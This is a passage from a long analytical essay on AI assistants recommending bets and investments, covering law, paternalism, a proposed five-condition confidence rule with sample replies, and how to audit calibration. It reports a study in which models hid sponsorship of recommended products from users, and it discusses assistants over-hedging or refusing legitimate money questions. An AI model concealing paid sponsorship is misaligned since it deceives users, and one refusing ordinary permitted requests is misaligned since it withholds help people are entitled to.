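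No court appears to have ruled on a bettor's claim against an AI company over a recommendation. American courts haven't settled whether Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post, protects text that a company's own model generates.

### Should share tips and betting tips have the same rules?

The table shows how the law treats a recommendation tailored to one person by a company in the business of giving such advice.

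| Recommendation | Legal category | Does the adviser need a financial licence or registration? |
|---|---|---|
| Buy shares in a large company | Investment | Generally yes |
| Back a team with a bookmaker at fixed odds | Bet | No |
| Buy total goals from a British spread-betting firm | Financial contract | Generally yes |
| Buy a contract on a team from Kalshi | Disputed | Possibly, if it is a swap |

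These differences don't match the risk to the user. A £500 holding in a large company might lose 40% in a bad year, while a £500 bet on an evenly handicapped game at -110 loses the whole stake about half the time, with an average loss of £23. Separate rules also give an AI company a reason to make its assistant careful about shares but not about parlays, although some of the same people buy both.

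The best argument for keeping the rules separate is that suitability doesn't work well for bets. Almost no ordinary bet is suitable for a customer who wants to make a profit, so a duty to recommend only suitable bets would nearly ban tips. If the customer just wants to enjoy a match, a £10 bet suits most adults, and asking about their savings would be intrusive. Newspapers have printed racing tips for well over a century without asking readers about their finances, and an American law requiring a licence to print them would probably violate the freedom of the press.

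Bookmakers are also better able to protect customers in one respect, because they can see deposits and refuse bets. But this helps only people who use a licensed bookmaker, and bookmakers earn more when customers keep losing.

These objections are mostly about advice on what to bet on. They are weaker against a duty that applies only when an assistant tells a particular person how much to stake, because someone who can't afford to lose £500 can't afford to lose it on a share or a team. Legislators could impose that duty without restricting published tips. Investment law gives companies a reason not to ask about a user's finances, and legislators would have to avoid repeating that flaw.

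## What hedging every answer protects and what it costs

An AI company could avoid many of these legal risks by having its assistant hedge or decline whenever a question involves money. This would also protect some users who would have lost their rent money by following a confident recommendation. But everyone else would go without a useful answer, including people who only want to know whether to pay off a credit card before buying shares.

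### The case for definite answers

Adults may spend their money on risks that other people think foolish. Nobody asks someone who buys a £60 concert ticket to prove it is a good investment, and a £10 bet costs less. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that if people are free to do something, others must be free to advise them to do it. He was unsure only about advisers who earn their living by encouraging what society considers an evil, such as the keeper of a gambling house. By that test, an assistant with no stake in a bet may recommend it, but the case is doubtful if the assistant's owner earns a commission from a casino.

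Hedging also withholds advice from people who have no other source of it. Only 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice, and Mills estimates that £300 billion of savings sits in low-interest accounts. Someone who keeps £10,000 at 1% when a similar account pays 4% gives up £300 a year, and an assistant can point that out without making a forecast. *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) reports that about 40% of people in the United States have worked with a human adviser, while more than half have asked AI for financial advice.

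A user who doesn't get a pick from an assistant may still want to bet, and can find a tipster on social media within a minute. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), a paper on how chatbots respond to vulnerable people, warns that overly restrictive answers lead users to disengage or look for ways around the restriction. That is plausible, but no study appears to have followed bettors who were refused a pick to see whether they get worse advice elsewhere or don't bet.

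The tone of a refusal may matter too. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how 16 language models responded to 14 categories of harmful request. The refusals were mostly explicit and strongly moralising, and the models softened them mainly by offering safer alternatives. Someone who already feels guilty about gambling may respond to a lecture by not mentioning the problem next time, which makes it harder for the assistant to help.

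A less obvious problem with adding a caveat to every answer is that users can't tell which answers are reliable. Suppose that 60 of an assistant's 100 answers about money are reliable and 40 aren't. If all 100 carry the same warning, any given answer still has a 60% chance of being reliable. Now suppose the assistant puts the warning on 36 of the unreliable answers and only 6 of the reliable ones. An answer without a warning is then reliable 54 times in 58, or 93% of the time, and an answer with one is reliable 6 times in 42, or 14%. An assistant can often make this distinction by checking whether an answer depends on a forecast, as "this coin will double" does and "pay off the card that charges 25%" doesn't.

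### A lifetime of following an assistant's advice

Economists at MIT and Stanford have estimated how much people could gain from an AI assistant's advice on saving. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write three messages to an AI adviser: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year, and one asking how to invest their savings. Most messages were brief. Only about a third of the financial descriptions included a dollar amount, and Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, describes a typical question as asking where to invest $50 now and $25 a month afterwards.

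The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and follow the advice every year. For each person and year, they took messages from a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, replaced the numbers with the simulated person's own, and sent them to GPT-5.2. A smaller model converted the written answer into dollar amounts to spend, save and invest. Random draws based on American data then determined the person's pay, any job loss and investment returns before the next year began.

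| | Respondents' actual finances | Simulated people who follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Own any shares or share funds | About two thirds | Nearly all |
| Average share of savings in shares | About 30% | About 65% |
| Have less than $10,000 | More than 20% in every age group | Almost nobody from age 30 |

The advice also reduced people's exposure to shares after about age 45, as standard economic theory recommends. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

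These gains depend on people following the advice for decades. When the researchers applied a single answer to each respondent's present finances, the share who own stocks rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points. The simulated people also can't borrow, so they have none of the debts that stop many real people from saving. And the study leaves out people who receive the advice but don't follow it.

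The advice was weakest after a job loss. When the simulated worker's income fell by about half, GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by a similar proportion, even if the worker had plenty of savings. In the economists' model, spending barely falls because the worker draws on those savings. GPT-5.2 recommended an emergency fund to most people but didn't tell them to draw on it enough after losing a job. A longer prompt written by the researchers, with full financial details, made the cut smaller and shorter.

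GPT-5.2's recommended savings were also higher than the theory can easily justify. Choukhmane and colleagues calculated that its advice would be ideal for someone with a discount factor of 1.034, meaning a person who gives next year's well-being 3.4% more weight than this year's. They suggest that the advice may be paternalistic, with a high target to allow for people who fall short of it. Someone who follows it exactly will have less to spend while young than they would probably choose.

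Users who wrote different prompts also got different advice. The researchers repeated the simulation with messages from one group at a time, keeping everyone's pay, job losses and market returns the same:

| Whose messages | Wealth at 60, compared with the opposite group | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Women | $60,000 lower (4.1%) | Less in shares |
| People with lower financial literacy | $46,000 lower (4.1%) | Less in shares |
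| People who hadn't used AI for financial advice | $100,000 lower (5.7%) | Lower savings |

To find out why women got different advice, the researchers took messages that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. GPT-5.2 recommended about 1 percentage point less in broad share funds each year when a woman had written the message, whichever label it carried. The "I am a woman" label lowered the recommendation by another half a point. A safer portfolio can suit a cautious saver even if it leaves them with less wealth, but the label contained no information about the person's caution.

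These gaps are a reason to ask questions instead of hedging. "It depends on your circumstances" is most useful to people who already know which circumstances matter. Someone with little financial knowledge would get more from being asked whether they have debts and when they will need the money.

### Why good advice on saving doesn't justify picks

The simulation can't show whether an assistant is good at picking shares. Choukhmane and colleagues set the returns on single shares and on assets such as crypto so that neither could improve on a mix of bonds and a broad share fund, and a pick could only add risk. GPT-5.2 rarely recommended these investments anyway, and they made up about 1% of the money it allocated.

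Advice to build up savings and buy a cheap, broad fund doesn't depend on knowing better than the market. A person who follows it can do well even if every price is fair. Millions of people can also follow it at once, whereas a profitable bet stops being profitable once enough users place it.

Advice on saving can also be useful despite errors that would ruin a betting tip. When the researchers sent GPT-5.2 the same message five times, the percentage it recommended holding in shares typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 points. Portfolios with 60% and 66% in shares are both reasonable. But three points can separate a profitable bet from a losing one, so an estimate of a team's chances that varied half as much would be useless.

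An assistant that includes caveats can still be too definite about amounts. For TechRadar's *I asked AI for financial advice on everyday money decisions*, the journalist Becca Caddy told ChatGPT that she was 38 and had £20,000 in a savings account. It asked sensible questions about her circumstances, but it suggested how much to keep in cash and how much to invest before learning whether she owned a home or had dependants. She found that its confident tone tended to overshadow its caveats. One person's chats are weak evidence of how often this happens.

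### The case for restraint

Confident picks do the most harm to a minority of users, and often nothing in their requests identifies them. "Who should I back tonight?" could come from someone spending $10 for fun or from someone who has been losing since lunchtime. If a million people ask and 2% of them are betting money they need for bills, an assistant that always answers gives a pick to 20,000 people who would be better off without one.

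A human tipster's mistakes affect only that tipster's followers, and other tipsters make different ones, but a popular assistant repeats the same mistake in every conversation. Mills lists herding and common points of failure among the dangers when many firms and consumers rely on similar models. A policy of giving picks therefore has to work for all the assistant's users, including those who hide their losses.

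A choice is also harder to defend as the user's own if the user is badly informed or addicted. In a 2013 essay in The New York Review of Books, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued, against Mill, that outsiders may know the probabilities much better than the person choosing, and that people are often too optimistic about risks to themselves. Bettors who expect to break even are an example. But if users don't know the odds, that is mainly a reason to explain them, which an assistant can do while still answering the question.

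Addiction is different because information may not change the person's behaviour. If someone joins a self-exclusion scheme on Sunday and asks for an unlicensed casino on Friday, the two wishes conflict, and the assistant has to act against one of them. The Sunday decision was probably more considered, so declining to name a casino respects the user's own choice.

### Soft paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good. Mill opposed it, but he thought a passer-by may pull someone back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn them, because they want to cross the river and don't want to fall into it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to explain soft paternalism, the view that the state may interfere only to determine whether a person is acting voluntarily and knows the relevant facts. If the traveller understands the danger and still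 wants to cross, the passer-by must let them.

The harm from a bet is possible but not certain. In such cases, Mill thought others should warn the person but not stop them, unless the person is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think clearly. By that standard, an assistant should answer a user who understands what a bet costs on average. But a user who has lost four bets this evening and wants a fifth may be too absorbed in winning the money back to weigh the risk.

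The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed soft paternalism in *Harm to Self* (1986). He held that the riskier and less reversible an action is, the more voluntary it should be for others to leave the person alone. By this standard, a $10 bet needs almost no checking, while a bet with borrowed money needs a good deal.

A strict version of this standard could justify overriding almost anyone. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus paternalism*, defended Mill's ban on paternalism and objected that strict tests of voluntariness tend to confuse voluntary choices with rational ones. Most bets are irrational as a way to make money, so an assistant that took this as a sign that the bettor wasn't choosing freely would refuse nearly everybody. The test should be whether the user understands the odds and can stop, and someone who enjoys betting as an expensive hobby may meet both conditions.

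Others accept hard paternalism, which protects people even from choices they make freely and with full knowledge. As Sunstein explains in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, the philosopher Sarah Conly is among those who defend coercion on the grounds that people make many mistakes. But this debate is mostly about laws, and an assistant that declines to name a team doesn't coerce the user, who can still place the bet. A refusal therefore needs less justification than a ban, though it also protects people less.

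### Helping people who err at little cost to others

Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, proposed a test that doesn't require anyone to decide whether a particular choice is voluntary. They call a measure asymmetrically paternalistic if it greatly helps people who make mistakes and costs other people little or nothing. Let *p* be the share of people who would make the mistake, *B* the average benefit to each of them, and *C* the average cost to each of the others. Leaving aside administrative costs and effects on companies' profits, which they also count, the measure is worthwhile if

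*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* > 0

or, rearranged, if *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). A measure that costs other people almost nothing can therefore be worthwhile even if it helps very few.

An assistant has four main ways to hold back, and they do very differently on this test.

A caveat takes only a few seconds to read, but its benefit is also tiny because general warnings have done little to change people's choices.

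**A stake limit** means that the assistant may name a team but won't suggest betting more than a small amount unless the user has shown that they can afford to lose more. The limit hardly affects someone who wants to bet $10, but it restricts someone who wants to win back $400 with one bet, so it mostly burdens the people it is supposed to help.

A delay gives a strong impulse time to fade. American rules let people cancel many door-to-door purchases within three days, an example that Camerer and colleagues discuss. Waiting a day to buy a fund that someone will hold for thirty years does almost no harm. A one-day delay on a bet on tonight's game is the same as a refusal, so a delay makes more sense for cryptocurrency or shares than for most sports bets.

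A refusal hurts ordinary users the most. They don't get the pick, which was probably worth little, or an explanation of why a parlay is a worse deal than a single bet.

Measures like these seem to force a choice between two groups. Korobkin (2009) points out in *Libertarian Welfarism* that a government has to require airbags in every car or none, so a paternalistic rule that benefits many people will also harm many others. An assistant is less constrained because it can answer one user and hold back with the next, provided it has some way to tell them apart.

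### Where the verdict changes

Suppose some of the people who ask for a pick are chasing losses or betting money they need, and a confident answer does each of them $200 of harm on average, including the bets that follow. The amounts in the table are illustrative assumptions. For example, refusing is assumed to prevent 30% of the harm, because the other 70% of at-risk users get a pick elsewhere and do just as badly. The $8 cost to other users comes mostly from withholding useful information, since a $50 four-game parlay loses about $6 more on average than a $50 single bet.

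| Measure, applied to everyone | Assumed benefit per person at risk (*B*) | Assumed cost per other user (*C*) | Worthwhile if the share at risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caveat | $2 | $0.10 | 4.8% |
| Stake limit | $40 | $1 | 2.4% |
| Delay | $50 | $4 | 7.4% |
| Refusal | $60 | $8 | 11.8% |

If 2% of the people asking are at risk, none of the four measures is worthwhile, and the assistant should simply answer. At 9%, which is close to the Lancet commission's estimate of problem gambling among people who bet on sport, the stake limit produces a net benefit of $2,690 per 1,000 requests, while refusing all 1,000 produces a net loss of $1,880. The stake limit remains the best of the four until the share at risk reaches 23%. Between 23% and 29%, a delay is slightly better, and above 29%, refusal is best.

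An assistant that can recognise warning signs doesn't have to treat everyone alike. In the earlier example, 40 of every 1,000 messages about betting show signs of a problem, and on these figures refusing all 1,000 would do more harm than good. But the more precise version of Smith and colleagues' classifier would be correct for 44% of the messages it flagged, which is enough to justify refusing a pick in those conversations. The more sensitive version would be correct for only 6%, which is enough to justify a caveat or a stake limit but not a refusal.

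The result also depends on how much weight severe harm deserves. Many people would not accept that a thousand small annoyances can outweigh one family's eviction, even if the annoyances add up to a larger dollar amount. If the harm is counted at $400 per person instead of $200, a general refusal becomes worthwhile at about 6% instead of 11.8%.

What refused users do next matters even more. If the 70% who go elsewhere find an unlicensed casino or a tipster who pushes bigger bets, they may suffer more harm than the assistant's pick would have caused. Once that harm exceeds about $286, or 43% more than the $200 from the assistant's pick, refusing hurts the at-risk group as a whole, and no share of at-risk users is large enough to justify it. An assistant can reduce this danger by declining only the pick and continuing to explain the odds and ask about the losses, which gives the user less reason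 to look elsewhere.

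## A rule for how confident a recommendation may be

AI companies publish rules for users and separate descriptions of how their models should behave. Both affect what happens when someone asks for a pick, but OpenAI's usage rules leave much about betting unspecified.

### What OpenAI's documents cover

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit people from using its services for "real money gambling". The policies don't define the phrase or mention tips. The ban might cover only people who run casinos, or it might also cover someone who asks ChatGPT which team to back before placing a lawful $10 bet. The wider reading would be awkward for OpenAI, which began showing Kalshi's odds in ChatGPT in July. Either way, the ban applies to users and doesn't settle what the model should answer.

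The same policies bar people from building AI tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. An earlier version of this clause led to reports that ChatGPT would stop giving financial advice, but the restriction had long been in OpenAI's terms, according to PPC Land's *Reports of ChatGPT financial advice ban prove unfounded*. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a briefing by the law firm Baker Donelson, says that users could still ask for such advice and that the revised wording was essentially an attempt to limit liability. Google and Anthropic also use disclaimers to shift liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*.

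OpenAI also requires human review before AI automates high-stakes actions, including financial transactions that materially affect someone's interests. An agent that put $5,000 into a coin without asking anyone would probably break this rule, while a $5 trade might not.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of its public description of model behaviour, deals with share tips more directly in an example where a user asks "should I buy Acme stock?" In the approved answer, the assistant declines to give direct financial advice, but says that broad index funds serve most people better than single shares and offers to set out the case for and against Acme. Declining and then only listing things to consider counts as a violation. OpenAI therefore wanted the model to be definite about the part of the question that needs no forecast.

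The 2025 version also ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. This ranking is easier to apply to a factual question, such as the population of Paraguay (one of the document's examples), than to a bet, because a good bet can still lose. For a bet, "right" has to mean that the decision was good at the offered price, whether or not the bet wins.

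In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and that supporting human agency means helping people to understand and choose for themselves. The model also shouldn't tell people what it thinks they want to hear (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026), which matters when someone has half decided to buy a coin.

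Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and considers them similar in philosophy and practice. In a passage quoted there, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility, but it shouldn't treat its guess as a decision the user has already made. Someone about to bet the rent might have the same regret, and under this approach the assistant would mention it without acting as if the user had already changed their mind. OpenAI gives a reason for this restraint in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. If models obeyed only the instructions that OpenAI considered good for society, the company would be judging morality on a very broad scale.

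These values still leave open how sure an assistant has to be before it says "bet on the home team".

### The candidate rule

The following rule is a synthesis of the evidence on prices, wording, harm and law, and isn't any company's policy. An assistant may confidently recommend staking money for profit only if all of these conditions hold:

1. A cautious, low estimate of the chance of winning is above the break-even probability after all costs.
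2. The assistant can name the source of the edge.
3. The person can bear the loss.
4. The venue is lawful where the person lives.
5. Nothing in the conversation suggests problem gambling.

If an assistant knows the margin on a bet, it can confidently advise someone who wants a profit not to take it. Unless somebody can point to an edge, the margin is the best estimate of what the bet will cost.

The low estimate in the first condition should start from the market price, because the market is usually the better forecaster. Let *m* be the market's probability with the bookmaker's margin removed, and *a* the assistant's own estimate. The low estimate is

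*L* = *m* + *w*(*a* − *m*)

where *w* is the share of the assistant's disagreement with the market that its past record supports. If the record is consistent with a range of values, the assistant uses the lowest. Suppose the market gives the home team a 50% chance and the assistant gives it 60%. With *w* at 0.1, the low estimate is 51%, which is too little for a bet at -110. The bet passes only if *w* is above 0.24. When Tao and colleagues blended models' forecasts with the market price, the results were worse than the price alone, so the safest value for a general-purpose assistant is currently zero. On popular games it will almost never have grounds for a confident yes.

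The second condition rules out reasons that everyone already knows, such as a team's recent form. Acceptable reasons are usually about the price. For example, a bookmaker might advertise +120 on a team when other bookmakers offer -110 on both that team and its opponent. The equal odds imply that each team has a 50% chance of winning, and a bet at +120 breaks even at 100/220, or 45.5%. A $10 bet therefore gains $1 on average, which the bookmaker funds from its advertising budget. An assistant can recommend that bet without any opinion about the teams, provided the other conditions hold.

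Advising against a bet is much safer than recommending one. Suppose the true chance of each side in evenly handicapped games varies around 50% with a standard deviation of two percentage points. At -110, a given side is worth backing about 12% of the time. An assistant that knows nothing about basketball would therefore be right about 88% of the time if it advised against every bet, compared with 12% if it recommended every bet. When it wrongly advised against a bet, the user would miss an average gain of less than 2 cents per dollar bet.

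The rule applies to recommendations to stake money. The assistant can still tell a fan which team is more likely to win, or tell someone who is going to bet anyway which of two prices is better.

### What a well-stated recommendation contains

To check a recommendation, a user needs it to include a probability or range, the break-even figure, what would change the answer, and one relevant caveat.

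The assistant has to give the probability as a number so that the user can compare it with the price. The 2025 Model Spec's default was to avoid percentages unless a user or developer asked for them. That makes sense for most conversation, but questions about bets should be an exception. When the assistant is unsure, a range is better than a single figure. If it gives the home team a 48–54% chance of winning and the break-even probability is 52.4%, the user can see that the bet may lose money on average.

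If the assistant says what would change its answer, the user can act on new information without starting again. Better odds will often change the answer on a sports bet, and a debt or a date when the user needs the money may change it for savings.

A caveat should be specific to the decision. For example, "The starting line-up isn't out yet" is more useful than "AI can make mistakes". One caveat is usually enough, because a user who reads six may miss the one about betting rent money.

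### Five requests

**Should I take insurance at blackjack?** When the dealer's face-up card is an ace, players can take insurance, a side bet that pays 2 to 1 if the dealer's hidden card is worth ten. It breaks even if that happens one time in three. With many decks, 4 cards in every 13 are worth ten, so the chance is only 30.8%. The average result per unit staked is 2 × 4/13 − 9/13, or −1/13, a loss of 7.7%. The assistant can be blunt:

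> "No, insurance is a bad bet. The dealer has a ten about 31% of the time and you need 33% to break even, so you lose nearly 8 cents per dollar. It's only worth taking if you're counting cards and know that more than a third of the remaining cards are tens."

The dealer will still turn over a ten on almost a third of these hands, and the user may then think the advice was wrong. It was right, because nobody could see the card when the user had to decide.

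The same reasoning applies to "even money", which casinos offer to players who already have blackjack when the dealer shows an ace. A player who accepts is certain to make a profit equal to the stake. A player who declines has a 9/13 chance of making one and a half times the stake and otherwise makes nothing, for an average profit of 1.04 times the stake. A user may prefer the certain amount, but it costs them about 4% of the stake on average.

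**Who should I back tonight?** Suppose again that the home team is favoured by 4 points and both sides are at -110. The assistant's own estimate is 51%, and it has no record of beating the market on such games. Its confident advice is about the price:

> "I wouldn't bet on this game to make money. I give the home team a 48–54% chance of winning by more than 4, and at -110 you need 52.4% to break even. If you want a bet for fun, $10 on either side costs about 45 cents on average, or about half that if you can find -105. The line-ups aren't out yet, but the odds will probably move as soon as they are."

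The assistant can still help a fan who wants to bet. It can recommend comparing prices to find a cheaper bet, which requires no forecast. If the user only wants to know who will win, the assistant can name the home team and leave out the arithmetic.

**Should I buy this coin with ten times leverage?** The user has $500 and wants to hold the position for a week. At ten times leverage, the $500 controls $5,000 of the coin. If fees and financing come to 0.3% of the position, they cost $15, or 3% of the user's money, and the coin has to rise 0.3% before the trade breaks even.

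The bigger danger is a fall of about 10%, which would wipe out the deposit. If the coin's daily price changes have a standard deviation of 4% and no trend, there is roughly a one-in-three chance of such a fall at some point in the week.

> "No. I have no reason to think this coin is underpriced, and it would have to rise 0.3% just to cover your costs. There's also about a one-in-three chance that a dip wipes out your whole $500 this week, even if you're right about where the price ends up. If you want to own the coin anyway, buying a small amount without leverage avoids that risk, though it could still lose most of its value."

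The one-in-three figure depends on how volatile the coin is, so the assistant should calculate it from recent prices, which it can do without predicting whether the coin will go up. For some users, the venue is also a problem, because in 2021 the FCA barred firms from selling derivatives based on crypto tokens to ordinary consumers in Britain.

**Should I use an index fund for my retirement?** The user is 35 and can save $300 a month for thirty years. An index fund has no winning side, so in the first condition, break-even is what the money would earn in a savings account, and the cautious estimate is a low but plausible return on shares after fees. The gain comes from company profits.

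> "Yes, a cheap, broad share index fund is a good default for money you won't need for decades. I'd plan on 2–6% a year above inflation, compared with perhaps 0–1% for cash. I'm assuming you have no expensive debt and a few months' spending in the bank. If not, I'd sort those out first. The fund could halve, so this only works if you can leave the money invested."

The assistant can be even firmer about fees. If the shares earn 5% a year above inflation, a fund that charges 0.1% a year leaves the user with about $245,000 in today's money, while one that charges 1% leaves about $208,000. If the shares do badly, the cheaper fund still leaves the user with more, by a similar proportion.

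**What can I bet on to win back my rent?** The user has gambled away most of the rent and has $300 left, but needs $900 by Friday. The assistant doesn't need a forecast here either. Every available bet loses money on average, so the user can't end up with more than $300 on average. If *p* is the chance of reaching $900, that average is at least 900*p*, so *p* can't exceed one third. This limit applies to one long shot, a series of small bets or any staking system.

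> "I won't suggest a bet for this. However you bet the $300, your chance of getting to $900 is less than one in three, and you'd probably lose the $300. I'd keep the money, tell your landlord today that you can pay part of the rent, and ask for time to pay the rest. Have you been betting to win back losses? If so, a gambling helpline can help you tonight, and your bank may be able to block betting payments."

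Even a bet with a real edge would fail the third and fifth conditions. The assistant leaves the decision to the user and doesn't recommend which bet to make.

### Objections to the rule

A user who knows the rule may lie to meet its conditions, for example by saying that the stake is spare money when it isn't. This affects only how much the assistant is willing to see them stake. It doesn't change the price or create an edge, so the answer at -110 is still no. The lie does more harm when a bet passes on price, as the +120 offer does, but a low default stake limits that harm. The assistant should also take into account what the user said earlier. If they mentioned unpaid rent at seven o'clock, it should still consider that when they say at eight that the money is spare.

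Companies can also get around the rule by building a betting-tips app on the model and instructing the model to drop the conditions. The 2025 Model Spec let developers override its section on regulated advice. A sensible version of this rule would let them change the format and tone, but not the conditions on lawful venues and problem gambling.

The model may also misjudge its own edge. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that current models often fail to abstain on factual questions when they should, and a forecast gives a model even less to check itself against. So *w* has to come from recorded results, not from how sure the model is. Where there is no record, *w* is zero. Ordinary software should also do the comparison with the break-even probability, since Zheng found that models' choices departed from their own stated probabilities even when the models were instructed to follow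 them.

A model can invent a source for an edge as easily as it can invent an injury, so the second condition is only as reliable as the check on that source. A user can check in a minute whether one bookmaker offers +120 while the others offer -110, but a claim that the away team looks tired is almost impossible to verify.

Anyone who follows this cautious rule will miss some good bets. Passing up a $10 bet at -110 with a true 55% chance of winning gives up 50 cents on average. That loss seems worth accepting to avoid many worse bets, though a professional with a proven model would reasonably ignore the assistant's advice.

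Questions about income and debts can be intrusive, and someone who wants a tip for a $10 bet shouldn't have to disclose their salary. The rule rarely requires it. In the blackjack, basketball and coin examples, the answer is no for anyone seeking a profit, however rich they are. In the retirement example, the assistant states its assumptions about debt and savings, and the user can check them privately. The 2025 Model Spec recommended the same approach when a question would only waste the user's time. If a bet does pass the test on price, the assistant can suggest a small stake without asking anything, and ask about the user's finances only if they want to bet more.

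The objection that fixed rules work badly in situations that call for judgement is harder to answer. OpenAI has itself moved towards relying on judgement. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that OpenAI aims for models to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Mowshowitz observes that the Model Spec still consists of principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue. An assistant with good character might handle the rent request well without any list of conditions.

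That kind of discretion doesn't suit arithmetic, however. Whether 51% is enough at -110 doesn't depend on character, and models get it wrong. A rule with numbers is also easier to test, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test suite that OpenAI already has for measuring how well its models follow the Model Spec. The other conditions leave more to judgement, because no formula can determine whether "I feel awful about last night's bets" is a sign of addiction or a joke about a lost fiver.

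Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new Model Spec's examples have answers so obvious that they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The same is true of the blackjack and rent examples. A harder case is the bookmaker's +120 offer when the user used to bet every day, hasn't placed a bet for a year and shows no sign of distress. The bet gains a dollar on average, the user can afford to lose the $10 stake, and the venue is lawful. But bookmakers make such offers to bring customers back, and the user might go on to lose far more than a dollar on later bets.

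The rule, read literally, would allow the assistant to recommend the offer. A better answer would give the arithmetic, explain what the bookmaker hopes to gain, and ask why the user stopped betting. If they stopped because they were losing control, the fifth condition applies and the assistant should advise against the bet. If they had only lost interest in the sport, the assistant can recommend staking $10 at +120 and nothing at the ordinary price.

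## How an assistant's confidence could be audited

The rule's first condition depends on *w*, the share of an assistant's disagreement with the market that its past record supports. Someone has to keep that record, and this is the main job of an audit. Auditors can also test conduct, such as whether the assistant notices signs of problem gambling. Those tests take hours or days, while proving skill at picking bets can take years.

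### Collecting the answers

An auditor should start with questions people ask, such as "who should I back tonight?", because an assistant may answer a formal request for a probability more carefully than it answers ordinary users. Developers can sample questions from real conversations, and outsiders can collect them from betting forums.

The auditor then asks each question many times, in new conversations with memory off. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of chatbots' product recommendations, notes that repeated requests can return different products. It also argues for testing the chatbots' websites, since shoppers don't usually use programming interfaces (APIs). An API makes it easy to repeat a question thousands of times, but it may lack the app's search tools, hidden instructions and odds displays.

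The auditor records the pick, the venue, the price, the stake and the stated confidence from each answer. The price has to be one a customer could have got at that moment, or the assistant gets credit for odds that were no longer available.

*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) offers a good template. It collected 8,736 forecasts from seven models on the 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. The software saved every prompt, raw answer and model version before kick-off and added the results only afterwards, so nobody could quietly drop a bad forecast. It also recorded whether a model had searched the web, which models with search switched on did for only 84.5% of forecasts.

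An answer that names a team and adds "but please bet responsibly" is still a recommendation. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) applies this principle to products, counting an endorsement even if it comes with generic caveats. Without such a rule, an assistant could pass the audit by adding a disclaimer to every pick.

Large audits use a second model to classify the answers, and a small mistake in this step can ruin the results. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated a study of sponsored recommendations from its published description. It first found that models recommended the sponsored product 4.7% of the time, while the original results suggested about 65%. The rate was wrong because the classifying model was limited to 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and used them all on reasoning before it gave a verdict. In another test, the classifying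 model counted the word "sponsor" in a model's private reasoning as disclosure to the user, so the measured rate of concealment was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original. Auditors should therefore check a sample by hand and publish their code and every answer.

### Turning words into probabilities

Many answers contain a word like "probably" instead of a number. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined earlier studies of how people interpret such phrases into a table of 115, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. These are some of its values:

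| Phrase | Average probability people assign |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92% |
| Very likely | 85% |
| Good chance | 72% |
| Likely | 66% |
| I could be wrong, but I think it's | 53% |
| Possible | 46% |
| Unlikely | 20% |

If an answer contains several phrases that express confidence, Duan and colleagues average their values. A pick called "likely" in one sentence and introduced with "I could be wrong, but I think it's" in another would count as 59%. Betting slang such as "a lock" isn't in the table, so an auditor would have to ask bettors what they think it means.

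Models don't always use words like "possible" as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put numbers on 11 expressions. The models' average for "possible" was about 51%, compared with 37% for people in the studies used for comparison. That human figure is nine points below the one in Duan and colleagues' table, so no single number for "possible" is very reliable.

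Duan and colleagues also fitted a separate table to each model, based on how often its answers were right when it used each phrase. If a model is right 60% of the time when it writes "very likely", its table would list the phrase near 60%. The table helps someone interpret that model's answers, but an audit should use the values people assign to these phrases, because users act on what they think the words mean. By that standard, a model that writes "very likely" for 60% chances is overconfident even if it does so consistently.

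The auditor should also ask the assistant for a probability, because words are too imprecise to judge a bet by. The auditor should ask only after the assistant has given its ordinary answer, so that the request can't influence that answer. If the assistant calls a bet "a strong pick" and then gives it a 53% chance of winning, the auditor should count the mismatch as a finding in itself.

### Building a calibration table

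Once the outcomes are known, the auditor groups the picks by stated probability and compares each group's probability with the share of its picks that won. The table shows invented results for 1,000 picks.

| Stated probability | Picks | Won | Share won | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 200 | 102 | 51% | 1 point |
| 57% | 200 | 108 | 54% | 3 points |
| 62% | 150 | 87 | 58% | 4 points |
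| 67% | 150 | 93 | 62% | 5 points |
| 72% | 100 | 66 | 66% | 6 points |
| 77% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 7 points |
| 82% | 50 | 38 | 76% | 6 points |
| 87% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 7 points |
| 92% | 25 | 21 | 84% | 8 points |
| 97% | 25 | 22 | 88% | 9 points |

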